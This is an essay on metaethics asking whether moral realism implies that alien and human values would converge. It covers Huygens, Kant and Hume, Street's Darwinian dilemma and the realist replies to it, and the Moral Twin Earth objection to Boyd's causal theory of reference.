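# Moral realism and whether alien and human values would converge

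## The question and the terms it needs

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes, feels or prefers. If it is correct, intelligent species on different planets might discover the same moral truths and come to live by them, much as they might discover the same laws of physics. Philosophers disagree about whether they would. The dispute belongs mainly to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and whether any are true, but it also draws on psychology, evolutionary biology and the study of artificial minds.

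The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin has brought the sceptical view to a wide readership through his *Three-Body* trilogy, about an alien invasion of Earth. In *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*, Hsu (2015) quotes Liu's postscript to the American edition of the first novel. Liu observes that humans have reached other continents and destroyed the civilizations there through warfare and disease. Yet when they look at the stars, they "turn sentimental" and expect aliens to obey "a self-evident universal code of conduct". He thinks people should assume the opposite and be ready for the worst intentions.

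Vacchablogga's *Moral realism and alien invasions* (2019), a post on a philosophy blog, reconstructs the remark as an argument from the falsity of moral realism. If realism is false, aliens are less likely to share human moral beliefs, including the belief that enslaving intelligent creatures is wrong. They are therefore more likely to try to enslave humans, so humans should be on their guard, for instance by not giving aliens directions to Earth.

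The post defends only the first inference. Sufficiently intelligent aliens probably know that nothing travels faster than light, because that truth is there for anyone to discover. If the wrongness of slavery is also there to discover, they probably know that too. If moral truths are instead like truths about what is funny or tasty, aliens have no particular reason to agree with us. Vacchablogga concedes that evolution might have pushed them towards our beliefs anyway, but the post claims only that agreement is more likely if realism is true.

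The later step, from what aliens believe to what they do, is less secure, so someone could fully accept moral realism and still share Liu's fear. Human societies have kept slaves even though some of their own members judged slavery wrong. Liu's example of conquest on Earth also fits badly with the reconstruction, because many of the conquerors came from societies whose moral codes forbade murder and theft.

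### Five steps from moral truth to a shared future

Convergence means independent civilizations arriving at the same values. To get there from moral realism takes five steps:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. Intelligent species can come to know these truths.
3. The moral thought of different species is about the same truths.
4. Knowing the truths motivates those who know them.
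5. That motivation governs what the civilization as a whole does.

In *The ethics of ET*, the philosopher Tim Mulgan describes a position that needs all five. He asks why astronomers see no trace of alien civilizations if life is common. One possible answer is that no species can master the universe on a large and lasting scale without also discovering objective values, and that this discovery changes its motives so that it abandons any expansion it had planned. Mulgan calls the view very controversial. His version is unusually demanding because it allows no exceptions, since a single maverick species or group could do something visible for a very long time. The ordinary convergence claim requires only that most reflective civilizations reach roughly the same values.

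Even so, the doubts about each step compound. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance, and treated the steps as independent, would give the whole chain about one chance in three. The steps are not independent, however, since a view about what moral truths are usually comes with a view about how anyone could know them. Values might also converge in some other way even if a step fails.

### What moral truths might be

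Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Non-naturalists hold that they do not reduce to the facts science discovers. In Mulgan's example, to say that murder is wrong is to say that it has a non-natural property, wrongness, and the statement is true because murder has that property. He describes this as a minority position that is gaining respectability, thanks in part to Thomas Nagel, T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts. One naturalist might say that wrongness just is the property of causing needless suffering, in the way that water just is H₂O.

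Moral anti-realists reject the first step. On their view there are no such truths, or moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who judge. The main varieties are these:

- **Error theory**: moral claims purport to state objective facts, and there are no such facts to state. "Stealing is wrong" is then in the same position as "this house is cursed": the speaker means it, but nothing is cursed.
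- **Subjectivism**: moral truth depends on the preferences of the person judging. On the simplest version, if Ana prefers a world with wild tigers and Ben prefers one without, each speaks truly in calling the preferred world better. More refined versions appeal to what an idealised Ana or Ben would prefer.
- **Constructivism**: moral truths are whatever comes out of a suitable procedure of reasoning or choice. Breaking promises is wrong, for example, because rational agents choosing rules for a common life would forbid it.

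Subjectivism counts as anti-realism on the definition used here, because it makes moral truth depend on attitudes. However, academic philosophers often class it as a weak form of realism, as Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

The dispute over realism also doesn't settle whether values would converge. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that an anti-realist follower of Kant and a naturalist realist could both predict that all humans would reach the same ideals after the right kind of reflection, while disagreeing about whether those ideals are really true. A non-naturalist could agree with an anti-realist that human values will never converge, but still hold that one set of them is correct. The question also arises within constructivism. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines accounts on which the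 idealised preferences of a community of advisers constitute the moral facts, and asks whether such advisers could still rank the same options differently. If they could, idealisation alone would not be enough to make two species, or even two humans, agree.

### Knowing the truths, and meaning the same by them

In most of the literature, the route to moral knowledge is reflection, which means revising one's values by correcting factual errors, removing inconsistencies and considering arguments, in favourable conditions and with plenty of time. For example, a cook who boils lobsters alive might read that lobsters probably feel pain, notice that she would condemn anyone who treated a cat that way, and conclude that boiling them alive is wrong.

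Some realists doubt that reflection would reach the moral truths. *Some Meta-Ethical Positions* includes the possibility that objective ethical truths exist but are vastly too complicated to fit in our minds, so that any fragment small enough to grasp would look random, like a ritual or a superstition. A more common objection is the evolutionary debunking argument, according to which natural selection shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true, so we have no reason to trust them if realism is true. If it is right, moral truths may still exist, but creatures like us have no access to them, and evolved aliens would presumably be in the same position.

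Two species could each know some moral truths and still know different ones. If human ethics derives from evolved human nature, as Mulgan says of normative naturalism, then species with very different natures will have quite different moral facts. For example, if animals spawn in the millions and never meet their young, their word for "wrong" might refer to whatever disrupts the spawning grounds. Their moralists could be right about everything they discuss without contradicting ours. A naturalist who identifies wrongness with needless suffering, wherever it occurs, can more easily resist this conclusion, but must then explain why the alien word refers to suffering at all.

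### From knowledge to conduct

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Motivational externalism is the view that someone can sincerely make that judgment without any such motivation. The Forethought essay gives the example of someone who comes to believe that stealing is wrong. Internalists hold that this person becomes, other things being equal, more averse to stealing, while externalists hold that the person could be no less ready to steal. Externalists therefore reject the fourth step, at least as a necessary truth, and they can point to the amoralist, a person who understands moral claims, appears to accept them and is unmoved by them.

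Internalism helps the convergence claim less than one might expect. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if moral beliefs are motivating, people may prefer not to acquire the ones that would require sacrifices. David Hume raised an older difficulty in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that morals "excite passions, and produce or prevent actions", that reason of itself is "utterly impotent" to do so, and that the rules of morality are therefore not conclusions of reason. A defender of convergence has to claim both that reason discovers moral truths and that moral beliefs motivate, but Hume used the second claim to deny the first.

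Convergence must also be in final goals, which are what an agent wants for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. A father who saves money for his daughter's schooling wants the money as a means and her good for its own sake. A species that avoids cruelty only because cruelty disrupts trade has not converged with us on final goals, and it may become cruel once trade stops mattering. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a mind could have almost any final goal however intelligent it is, is the best-known reason to doubt that intelligence alone would make species' final goals converge.

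To promote the good *de dicto* is to want to do whatever is in fact best, and so to change course on learning that something else is better. In the Forethought essay's example, Alice helps the poor and then learns that something else would be better. She would carry on if she helps them because she cares about the poor, but switch if she helps them because she thinks it is best. If externalism is true, new moral knowledge would change what a civilization does if its members have the second motive, but not if they have the first.

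Even if individuals are motivated by moral facts, their civilization may not act on them. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, the computer scientist Wei Dai describes a possibility in which most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover moral facts and be motivated by them, but doesn't fully control what they do. They eventually build or become agents whose values are a compromise, partly shared with other species and partly their own. Moorhouse and MacAskill add obstacles that whole societies face. Competition might determine a society's future without anyone choosing it, false beliefs about non-moral matters might spread more easily than true ones, and early decisions might become permanent before anyone is in a position to make good ones.

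### Agreement in belief, in motive and in action

Convergence can be in belief (the same moral judgements), in motive (the same final goals) or in action (the same use of resources). Imagine a species whose philosophers, after ten thousand years of work on ethics, have concluded that cruelty is wrong, using arguments we would recognise. Everyone in the species accepts this conclusion, but nobody is motivated by it. They farm sentient animals in terrible conditions, and when a visitor objects, they agree and carry on. This species has converged with us in belief but not in motive or action. An internalist would say that this description is confused, and that these creatures do not sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong even though they call it "wrong".

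Species with different motives can act alike. If the price of feed rose until the farms closed, the species would treat animals much as a compassionate one would, but for reasons unrelated to compassion.

Agreement of that sort can break down as power grows. The Forethought essay gives a human example. Some people think a good life consists in pleasure, and others think it consists in satisfied preferences. Both favour health, which serves either end. But given the technology to produce exactly what their theories recommend, they would build very different lives. So if two young civilizations both pursue energy, knowledge and security, that is weak evidence of what either would do with a galaxy.

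### Huygens and Kant

The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens raised the convergence question in *Cosmotheoros*, a book published after his death and translated into English in 1698 as *The Celestial Worlds Discover'd*. He argued by analogy that anyone who has seen the inside of a dog will expect to find a heart and a stomach in an ox, and that since the Earth is one planet among several, the others probably have plants, animals and some creature capable of reason. He then asked whether that creature's reason must be the same as ours, and answered that it must, in justice and morality as well as in science. He said it was not even possible that what we call "just and generous" should count as "unjust Villany" on Jupiter or Mars. He reasoned that the Creator everywhere intends the preservation of his creatures, that social life depends on reason like ours, and that a reason that inverted justice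 would destroy what it was meant to protect.

In the next sentence he qualifies this. The planet-dwellers' morality and passions may be "somewhat different from ours" in matters of friendship, anger, honesty and modesty, whereas in geometry their reason "must be exactly the same". A few pages earlier he had also granted them our vices, reasoning that danger and want sharpen the wits. So although he made an early case for shared justice, he was surer about shared mathematics and did not expect shared justice to produce good behaviour.

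Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), starts from the idea of a moral law rather than a premise about a Creator's aims. He says such a law must carry absolute necessity, so the command not to lie is valid "not merely for human beings" but for other rational beings too. Its ground must therefore lie in pure reason alone, not in human nature or circumstances. Kant later argues that if the law rested on experience of ourselves, we would have no right to extend to every rational nature what perhaps holds only for humanity.

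Hume had considered the same two options and chosen the other. In a 1740 letter to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, he regretted having to conclude that if sentiment alone determines morality, it concerns only human nature and human life. He argued that reason is the same for all rational beings, but only experience could tell us whether their sentiments are the same as ours, and we have no such experience.

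Kant's claim is about what binds rational beings, not how they will behave. He says humans are affected by so many inclinations that they can grasp the idea of pure practical reason but cannot easily make it effective in their lives. As Mulgan observes, Kantians claim only that motives should converge insofar as agents behave rationally. To predict that the motives of real civilizations will converge, one must also assume that civilizations reliably behave rationally once they pass some level of understanding.

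### What depends on the answer

A human-descended civilization is a future civilization that originates on Earth, whether it consists of biological humans, altered humans or AI systems. If humanity dies out, aliens may eventually fill the parts of the universe such a civilization could have reached. If all five steps hold, those aliens would use the space and energy roughly as our own reflective descendants would have, and the loss would fall mainly on the people, creatures and cultures of Earth. If one of the steps fails, and nothing else brings the two civilizations together, far more is at stake. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures. Two people who accept classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness, would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most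 efficiently. Aliens who shared our principles but differed on such details could fill a galaxy with something we would consider almost worthless.

The comparison does not automatically favour humans. According to the Forethought essay, if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. In that case, our descendants might be the ones who refuse to act on it. Later estimates try to quantify how much worse an alien future would be, which affects how to divide effort between preventing human extinction and improving what humanity does if it survives.

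## Whether any intelligent species could discover moral truths

Realists who think that aliens could learn moral truths usually start from things that aliens would almost certainly learn. A species on another planet could drop weights, split light and track its moons. In time it would reach laws of gravity and optics equivalent to ours, because observations of the same universe would expose its mistakes. Mathematics requires even less common ground. Anyone who can multiply can show that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number with a prime factor that isn't on the list, because dividing that number by any listed prime leaves a remainder of one. The proof doesn't depend on the reader's senses, body or home planet.

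### The comparison with physics and mathematics

Non-naturalists tend to compare morality with mathematics. Mulgan reports that secular non-naturalists argue moral facts are less strange than they seem, because we already need non-natural facts to explain logic, mathematics and the standards of good scientific practice. If a mind can learn about prime numbers by thinking, without perceiving them, it might learn about wrongness in the same way. Naturalists can appeal to the physical sciences instead. On their view, a species could discover which natural property wrongness is, much as chemists discovered what water is, by fitting its moral judgements together with everything else it knows.

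In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Roger Crisp (2025) gives something close to a simple proof of a moral principle. The principle is that if two acts are alike in every other way, we have a reason to choose the one that brings about more happiness. To answer the objection that maximising happiness sometimes requires an injustice, Crisp imagines two acts that produce exactly the same injustice and differ only in that one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could then deny the principle. An alien who understood the case would presumably have to accept it too. But the principle is weak, because it allows rights, desert or loyalty to outweigh happiness whenever other things are not equal, which is nearly always. Two species could both accept it and still disagree about almost every real decision.

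Critics of the comparison between moral and scientific discovery object that experiments cannot test moral beliefs. An astronomer with a false theory of gravity will eventually find a planet somewhere the theory did not predict, but a society that thinks slavery is permissible will not observe anything that contradicts its belief in the same way. Its members can measure how much slaves suffer, but someone who accepts all the measurements can still deny that the suffering makes slavery wrong.

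Moral inquiry has no agreed proofs. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) sets out the usual argument that moral inquiry is not a reliable way to discover moral facts. If it were, people who engaged in it should gradually come to agree. Scientific methods seem to filter out disagreements over time, whereas many moral disputes look permanent. Realists answer that people often share a principle and differ only about how it applies. For example, two societies may both permit killing only in extreme circumstances, but only the poorer one faces circumstances in which it allows infanticide. Realists attribute other disputes to self-interest and bad reasoning, and add that some moral questions may be too hard for us or have no determinate answer.

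David Enoch writes in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that realism claims only that some moral truths are objective. This makes realism easier to defend but convergence less significant. If only a few moral truths are objective, two species might discover all of them and still share few values.

Mathematical proofs also need axioms. Huygens thought that geometry on other planets must be exactly the same as ours, but since the nineteenth century mathematicians have studied consistent geometries in which Euclid's axiom about parallel lines is false. Humans and aliens could agree about what follows from each set of axioms without deciding which set is correct. In ethics this agreement would not be enough, because they would have to act on one set or another. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a similar difficulty about moral knowledge in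 general. The realist Timothy Williamson holds that we know many mind-independent normative truths. Clarke-Doane argues that even if we do, knowing the facts about what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

### Agreement in ideal conditions

Because actual people disagree so much, realists often claim that people would agree under better conditions. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claims that we and others would have similar normative beliefs if we all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the relevant arguments, and were free from distorting influences. His theory of moral knowledge depends on this claim because he thinks we can recognise some normative truths as self-evident. It would be hard to believe we have this ability if equally careful people in ideal conditions found opposite things self-evident.

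Parfit also tried to show that moral philosophers are closer to agreement than they appear. He argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles. The principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, he claimed, are also the only ones that everyone could rationally will to be universal and that no one could reasonably reject. He called the combined view the Triple Theory.

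Parfit's conditions are difficult to apply to aliens. He requires that everyone use the same normative concepts, which assumes the third of the five steps, that the moral thought of different species is about the same truths. He also requires that no one's judgement be distorted. Suppose a patient and well-informed alien still thinks that the strong may eat the weak. A follower of Parfit could say that something is distorting its judgement, but unless we can identify the distortion without assuming that the alien is wrong, no case could count against the claim that moral views would converge. Fitzpatrick notes more generally that if realists make the ideal conditions very demanding, no real human could meet them, but if they weaken the conditions, disagreement could more obviously persist. He adds that some realists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau, do not accept that realism requires convergence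 at all.

### A principle that selection would not have produced

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) make a more specific proposal in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They build on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought careful reflection reveals a few self-evident principles. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, two of these are prudence, which requires us to aim at our own good over our whole lifetime, and universal benevolence, which requires us to promote the good of everyone. Under this second principle, one individual's good is no more important than another's from what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. The two principles conflict whenever someone could do more good by sacrificing her own interests. Sidgwick thought reason could not settle such conflicts, so ethics could never be completely rational (Hauskeller, 2015).

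De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that how we evolved gives us reason to trust universal benevolence over partiality towards ourselves and our relatives. The ability to reason helps creatures survive, but it also lets them grasp truths that do nothing for their reproductive success, as mathematicians do. Universal benevolence seems to be such a truth. An animal that cared as much about strangers' offspring as about its own would have left fewer descendants, so selection should have pushed us away from the principle. If people who reflect carefully still find it self-evident, the most likely explanation is that they reached it by reasoning. By contrast, selection would have given us a bias towards ourselves and our relatives whether or not that bias was justified. Crisp adds that if benevolence is true *a priori*, meaning that reasoning alone can establish it, we should expect rational beings,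 including those on other planets, to converge on it, other things being equal.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism, though Crisp objects that most of these traditions base benevolence on social roles or reciprocity and are far from utilitarian impartiality. Even philosophers who expect convergence disagree about which moral theory it would lead to. A reviewer of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The Point of View of the Universe* observes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that they defend act utilitarianism, which Parfit's account of convergence leaves out.

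### Street's dilemma

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if humans grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, sisters would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The best-known modern argument of this kind is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006).

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. People nearly everywhere judge that their own survival is worth promoting, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. The opposite judgements are conceivable, but hardly anyone makes them. Selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by acting on inherited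 tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response. Other animals, such as chimpanzees, seem to share these tendencies, which in humans shaped the judgements that people put into words. Street asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like lions. Males would often feel a strong pull to kill offspring that were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. She thinks our considered moral views would then have been very different.

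Realists must say how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truths. If they say there is no relation, then selection has acted on our values like wind and tide on a boat bound for Bermuda, which might end up there, but only by luck. Since there are vastly many possible sets of values, most of our value judgements would then probably be false.

Street argues that reflection does not escape the influence of natural selection, because people can assess some of their value judgements only by relying on others. If selection has distorted all of these judgements, it has also distorted the ones we would use to correct the rest. If this is right, alien philosophers would not get any closer to the truth even by reflecting for ten thousand years.

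If realists instead say there is a relation, they have to claim that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Parfit suggested something similar to Street in correspondence, that selection may have given us the ability to respond to reasons, just as it gave cheetahs their speed and giraffes their long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Under a rival hypothesis, the adaptive link account, a value judgement has a function similar to the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. The judgement that we should help those who have helped us links being helped to helping in return, and ancestors who responded in that way left more offspring. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true.

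Street argues that the adaptive link account is better. It is simpler, because it does not need to assume moral truths. It also explains what advantage our ancestors gained. An animal benefits from noticing a fire because the fire could burn it, but a non-natural moral truth cannot physically harm anyone. The account also explains judgements that many people now reject. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which would have directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken cannot explain it as the perception of a truth.

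The fire example also shows why Street does not think her argument undermines physics. To explain why believing in fires and predators helped our ancestors, we have to mention actual fires and predators. Our starting beliefs about the physical world were therefore reliable enough for later inquiry to build on.

Realists might accept all this and say that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, just as humans can do astrophysics although selection did not favour astrophysicists. Street answers that grasping independent moral truths would take a sophisticated and specialised capacity, which could no more arise by accident than a fully developed eye could. Astrophysics extends simpler abilities to track physical objects, and those abilities did help our ancestors survive. Realists would need a simpler ability that already tracked moral truths, so they would be relying on the tracking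 account again. This reply is powerful against anyone who believes in a special moral sense, but less so against de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who appeal only to reason in general. Much of the disagreement is about whether the ability to reason well about other things is enough to discover a moral principle.

Pain looks like the best candidate for something that every sentient species would recognise as bad. Street considers two ways of understanding it. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation still counts as pain, and another drug made a patient enjoy it, it would be implausible to insist that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. If it no longer counts as pain, then the badness of pain depends partly on the creature's own attitude towards it. Realists can accept the second option.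 Street notes that whether Hitler was depraved depends on what Hitler valued, and that realists have no trouble allowing this. They can likewise say that nothing is a pain unless a creature dislikes it, but that it is bad for creatures to have sensations they dislike, whatever anyone thinks. They would still have to explain how we know this, given that selection would have led us to believe it whether or not it was true.

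Street concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes, not that nothing is valuable. On one such view, a value judgement is true for a person if it would survive scrutiny in light of their other values. It is then unsurprising that selection favoured many of the things we correctly value.

Her argument also relies on a form of motivational internalism. She says in a note that she assumes creatures are motivated to act on their value judgements, other things being equal. Without this assumption, it is less clear how selection could have acted on the judgements, since selection depends on what creatures do. Externalists can weaken the argument by rejecting the assumption, but they then lose the most direct explanation of how knowing moral truths would lead creatures to act on them.

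### Replies on behalf of realism

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists need to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent truths. He explains the correlation as a kind of pre-established harmony. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set them both. Similarly, a third factor might explain why our beliefs match the moral truths, even though neither causes the other. Enoch proposes survival as that factor, on the assumption that it is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures whose value judgements help them survive, such as the judgement that they should protect their young. If survival is good, many of those judgements will also be true. Creatures could therefore have reasonably accurate beliefs from which to begin moral reflection, without ever having perceived a moral fact.

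The weak point in Enoch's argument is the assumption that survival is good. Selection would have led us to believe this whether or not it was true, so a sceptic will say that Enoch has assumed what he needed to establish. Realists can answer that we cannot show our senses to be reliable without relying on them either, and few people think this is a good reason to distrust them. That seems a fair answer to a sceptic who demands a justification that assumes nothing, but it doesn't remove the element of luck. If painless extinction were in fact best, selection would still have produced creatures who were just as confident that survival is good, and they would be mistaken.

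Enoch's assumption also supports less than it first appears to, because selection favours whatever spreads a creature's own genes, not survival in general. A male lion, for example, can spread his genes by killing another male's cubs, and if the cubs' survival is good, selection has led him away from the moral truth.

Other realists think that one side of the dilemma is acceptable. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that selection tracked moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that Street has not added to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had. Even if he is right, those worries may have been serious, so his argument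 gives little reassurance that aliens would agree with us.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that evolution undermines many moral beliefs but deny that it undermines all of them. Sidgwick had answered Darwin in a similar way. He thought Darwin's remark about bees might cast doubt on the rules of common-sense morality, but not on the abstract principle of utilitarianism.

*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014) raises a serious objection to this selective approach. Universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally, but it does not specify what anyone's good consists in. To apply it we need further beliefs, such as that pain is bad, and hardly any belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If such explanations undermine partiality towards our own children, they should also undermine the belief that pain is bad, and any way of saving that belief might save partiality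 too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, none of them is at a disadvantage. Kahane compares this to discovering that we admire a cult leader only because someone brainwashed us, after which we would not go back to arguing about which of his qualities made him great.

Selection also may not explain egoism any better than it explains benevolence. Crisp and Kahane both point out that selection should favour a mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives. Strict egoism, the view that a person has reason to promote only her own good, goes well beyond that. Rational aliens might therefore discover both principles and be unable to choose between them, as Sidgwick was. In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) argues that benevolence is itself open to debunking. Kahane warns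 that philosophers' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already held.

Crisp now leans towards benevolence for a different reason. He imagines two distant planets. The rational beings on one are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason, while those on the other are entirely unselfish and give no special weight to a benefit because it would be their own. He finds the rationality of the first group more doubtful. But he also thinks that equally competent philosophers who disagree should each suspend judgement, and he sees as little sign of convergence in moral theory now as there was a century ago.

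Another reply is that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief, because evolution has influenced our judgements about both. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a course on epistemic normativity, describes this as a common response. But it is much harder to accept that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes than that reasons for action do. If they did, someone with unusual enough attitudes would have no reason to accept the evidence for evolution, on which Street's own argument rests.

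Street thinks the dilemma does extend to reasons for belief, though she does not argue for this in the paper. So the reply works only against people who are surer of realism about reasons for belief than they are of her argument. In another note, she imagines an alien investigator who has completely different values from ours but reaches her view of what values are, by the same arguments. She assumes that this alien shares our judgements about what counts as a reason to believe something. If those judgements also depend on each species' attitudes, then even agreement about science and philosophy is less secure than the comparison with physics suggests.

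### What each view predicts about another species

A technological species might have ancestors that lived like lions, and its males might still feel a strong pull to kill their rivals' young. Enoch's account suggests that this species would know that survival is good, at least its own. Its members would probably agree with us that famine is bad and medicine is good. Its philosophers might also come to value the survival of every infant, but the account doesn't guarantee this, because the tendency to kill rivals' young spread by helping males to reproduce. We can infer even less from the account about the species' views on liberty, beauty or whether to create new lives, because such views may have had little effect on survival.

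De Lazari-Radek and Singer would expect the philosophers to notice where the urge to kill came from and stop treating it as a guide to what is right. They think humans should be equally suspicious of the conviction that their own children matter more than other people's. If both species did this, they would agree that everyone's good counts equally. They might agree on little else, since the loyalties that set their moral codes apart would no longer be justified. If Kahane is right, neither species would have a justified view about what makes a life go well, so one could impartially fill its part of the galaxy with pleasure and the other with knowledge.

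On Street's view, reflection works with whatever each species already values. The philosophers would ask whether killing rivals' young fits with their other commitments, and they might give it up if they also cared about peace between families. If they found no conflict, they could go on endorsing it after any amount of reflection without making a mistake. The two species could still agree on a good deal, since almost any evolved species will value its own survival, and selection for cooperation could produce other shared values. But they would agree only to the extent that their starting values were similar. Someone who accepts Street's argument but remains a realist should expect the same pattern, and should also conclude that both species are probably wrong about most of what they value.

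Enoch and Street thus make similar predictions about survival, so meeting aliens who wanted to stay alive would not help us decide between them. An alien commitment to strict impartiality would be more informative, especially if we could find nothing in the species' past that had rewarded it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer predict such a commitment, while Street's view allows for it but gives no particular reason to expect it.

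We have a little evidence on this point. Mulgan notes that aliens who accepted total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, would try to transform the galaxy by creating as many happy beings as possible, and that we would notice. We have not noticed anything like this so far. If intelligent life is common, perhaps few species survive long enough to do this, or most never accept the principle, or they accept it but do not act on it. Mulgan also explores the view that objective values lead advanced species to give up expansion. For this view to be right, those values would have to be ones that many humans reject, such as contemplating the universe without interfering with it.

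## Whether alien moral concepts would refer to the same thing as ours

Even if every technological species can discover moral truths, two species might pursue different things without either making a mistake, because the truths they discover could be about different subjects.

In science, it would do little harm if alien and human words referred to different things. If alien physicists had a word for weight where ours have a word for mass, each side could make true claims about its own quantity and learn about the other's. Moral words are different because people use them to decide what to do, and nobody can perform two incompatible acts.

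Suppose there is a species whose members live for about ten years, in households that last for centuries. Their main word for guiding action is "dral". They teach their young to do what is dral, feel ashamed when they don't, and punish others who don't. They apply the word to whatever helps lines of descent to continue and thrive. All forty-one members of one household fall ill, and only one of them can still have children. There is enough medicine to cure either her or the other forty. The household gives it to her, everyone agrees that this was dral, and the forty die. Everyone knows how much they suffered. A human visitor says that the household ought to have saved the forty.

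Whether the household has made a moral mistake depends partly on what "dral" refers to. To work out what it refers to, we need a theory of reference, which explains what makes a word stand for one thing rather than another.

### Boyd's causal theory

Early naturalists tried to define "good" in non-moral terms, for example as "pleasant". In 1903 G. E. Moore objected that someone who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good. Later naturalists replied that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. Goodness might likewise be a natural property even if no definition of the word mentions that property.

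In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd proposes that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the word. On his theory, a word refers to the kind of thing that regulates its use. A kind does this if causal links between it and our use of the word tend, over time, to make what we say roughly true of it. For example, H₂O regulates our use of "water" because people can recognise clear cases of water, pass on roughly correct beliefs about it, and defer to chemists about hard cases.

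*From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) combines this theory with David Brink's suggestion that moral properties are those that bear on the survival and flourishing of human beings. The combined view makes sense of many moral disputes. Two physicists with very different theories of the electron are still talking about electrons, because electrons regulate how both of them use the word. Similarly, a slaveholder and an abolitionist can have opposite beliefs about the same property, goodness.

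On Boyd's theory, "dral" refers to the flourishing of lineages if that is what regulates the word's use. In that case, the household was right that curing the fertile member was dral. If the flourishing of individuals regulates our use of "ought", the visitor was right too. More reflection would make the species better at finding out what is dral. Its members might learn that lineages do better when the old are well fed, and so treat the old more kindly. But they would have no reason to start saving the forty unless this turned out to help the lineage.

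### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised an argument against this use of the causal theory. They modelled it on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and taps looks like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most people who consider the case judge that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. If an Earthling calls a glass of H₂O "water" and a Twin Earthling says it is not "water", they are not contradicting each other.

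Väyrynen describes the moral version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Suppose that people on Earth apply "good" to acts that maximise overall happiness, and resent those who fail to perform them. People on Moral Twin Earth also have the word "good". They use it to reason about well-being, are normally disposed to do what they call "good", and treat it as especially important in deciding how to act. But they apply it to acts that they could will as a universal law, which is Kant's test. So a different property regulates the word on each planet.

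If the causal theory is right, the two words refer to different properties. Suppose an Earthling says that killing an innocent person to save many lives is "good", and a Twin Earthling says it is "not good". According to the theory, both could be right, just as they could about water. Yet most people find it obvious that the two disagree. A defender of the causal theory must either deny that they disagree or accept that the theory is wrong about moral words.

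Horgan and Timmons reject the causal theory as chauvinistic, because it builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of its moral words. In the 1996 version of their thought experiment, all humans would, after perfect reflection, accept a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while all Martians would accept one based on duties. If the two species met, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons do not believe that all humans would agree even after perfect reflection. They cite Putnam's description of his dispute with his colleague Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Both were sophisticated philosophers who had thought the question through. If different properties regulated their moral words, the causal theory would imply that they were not really disagreeing.

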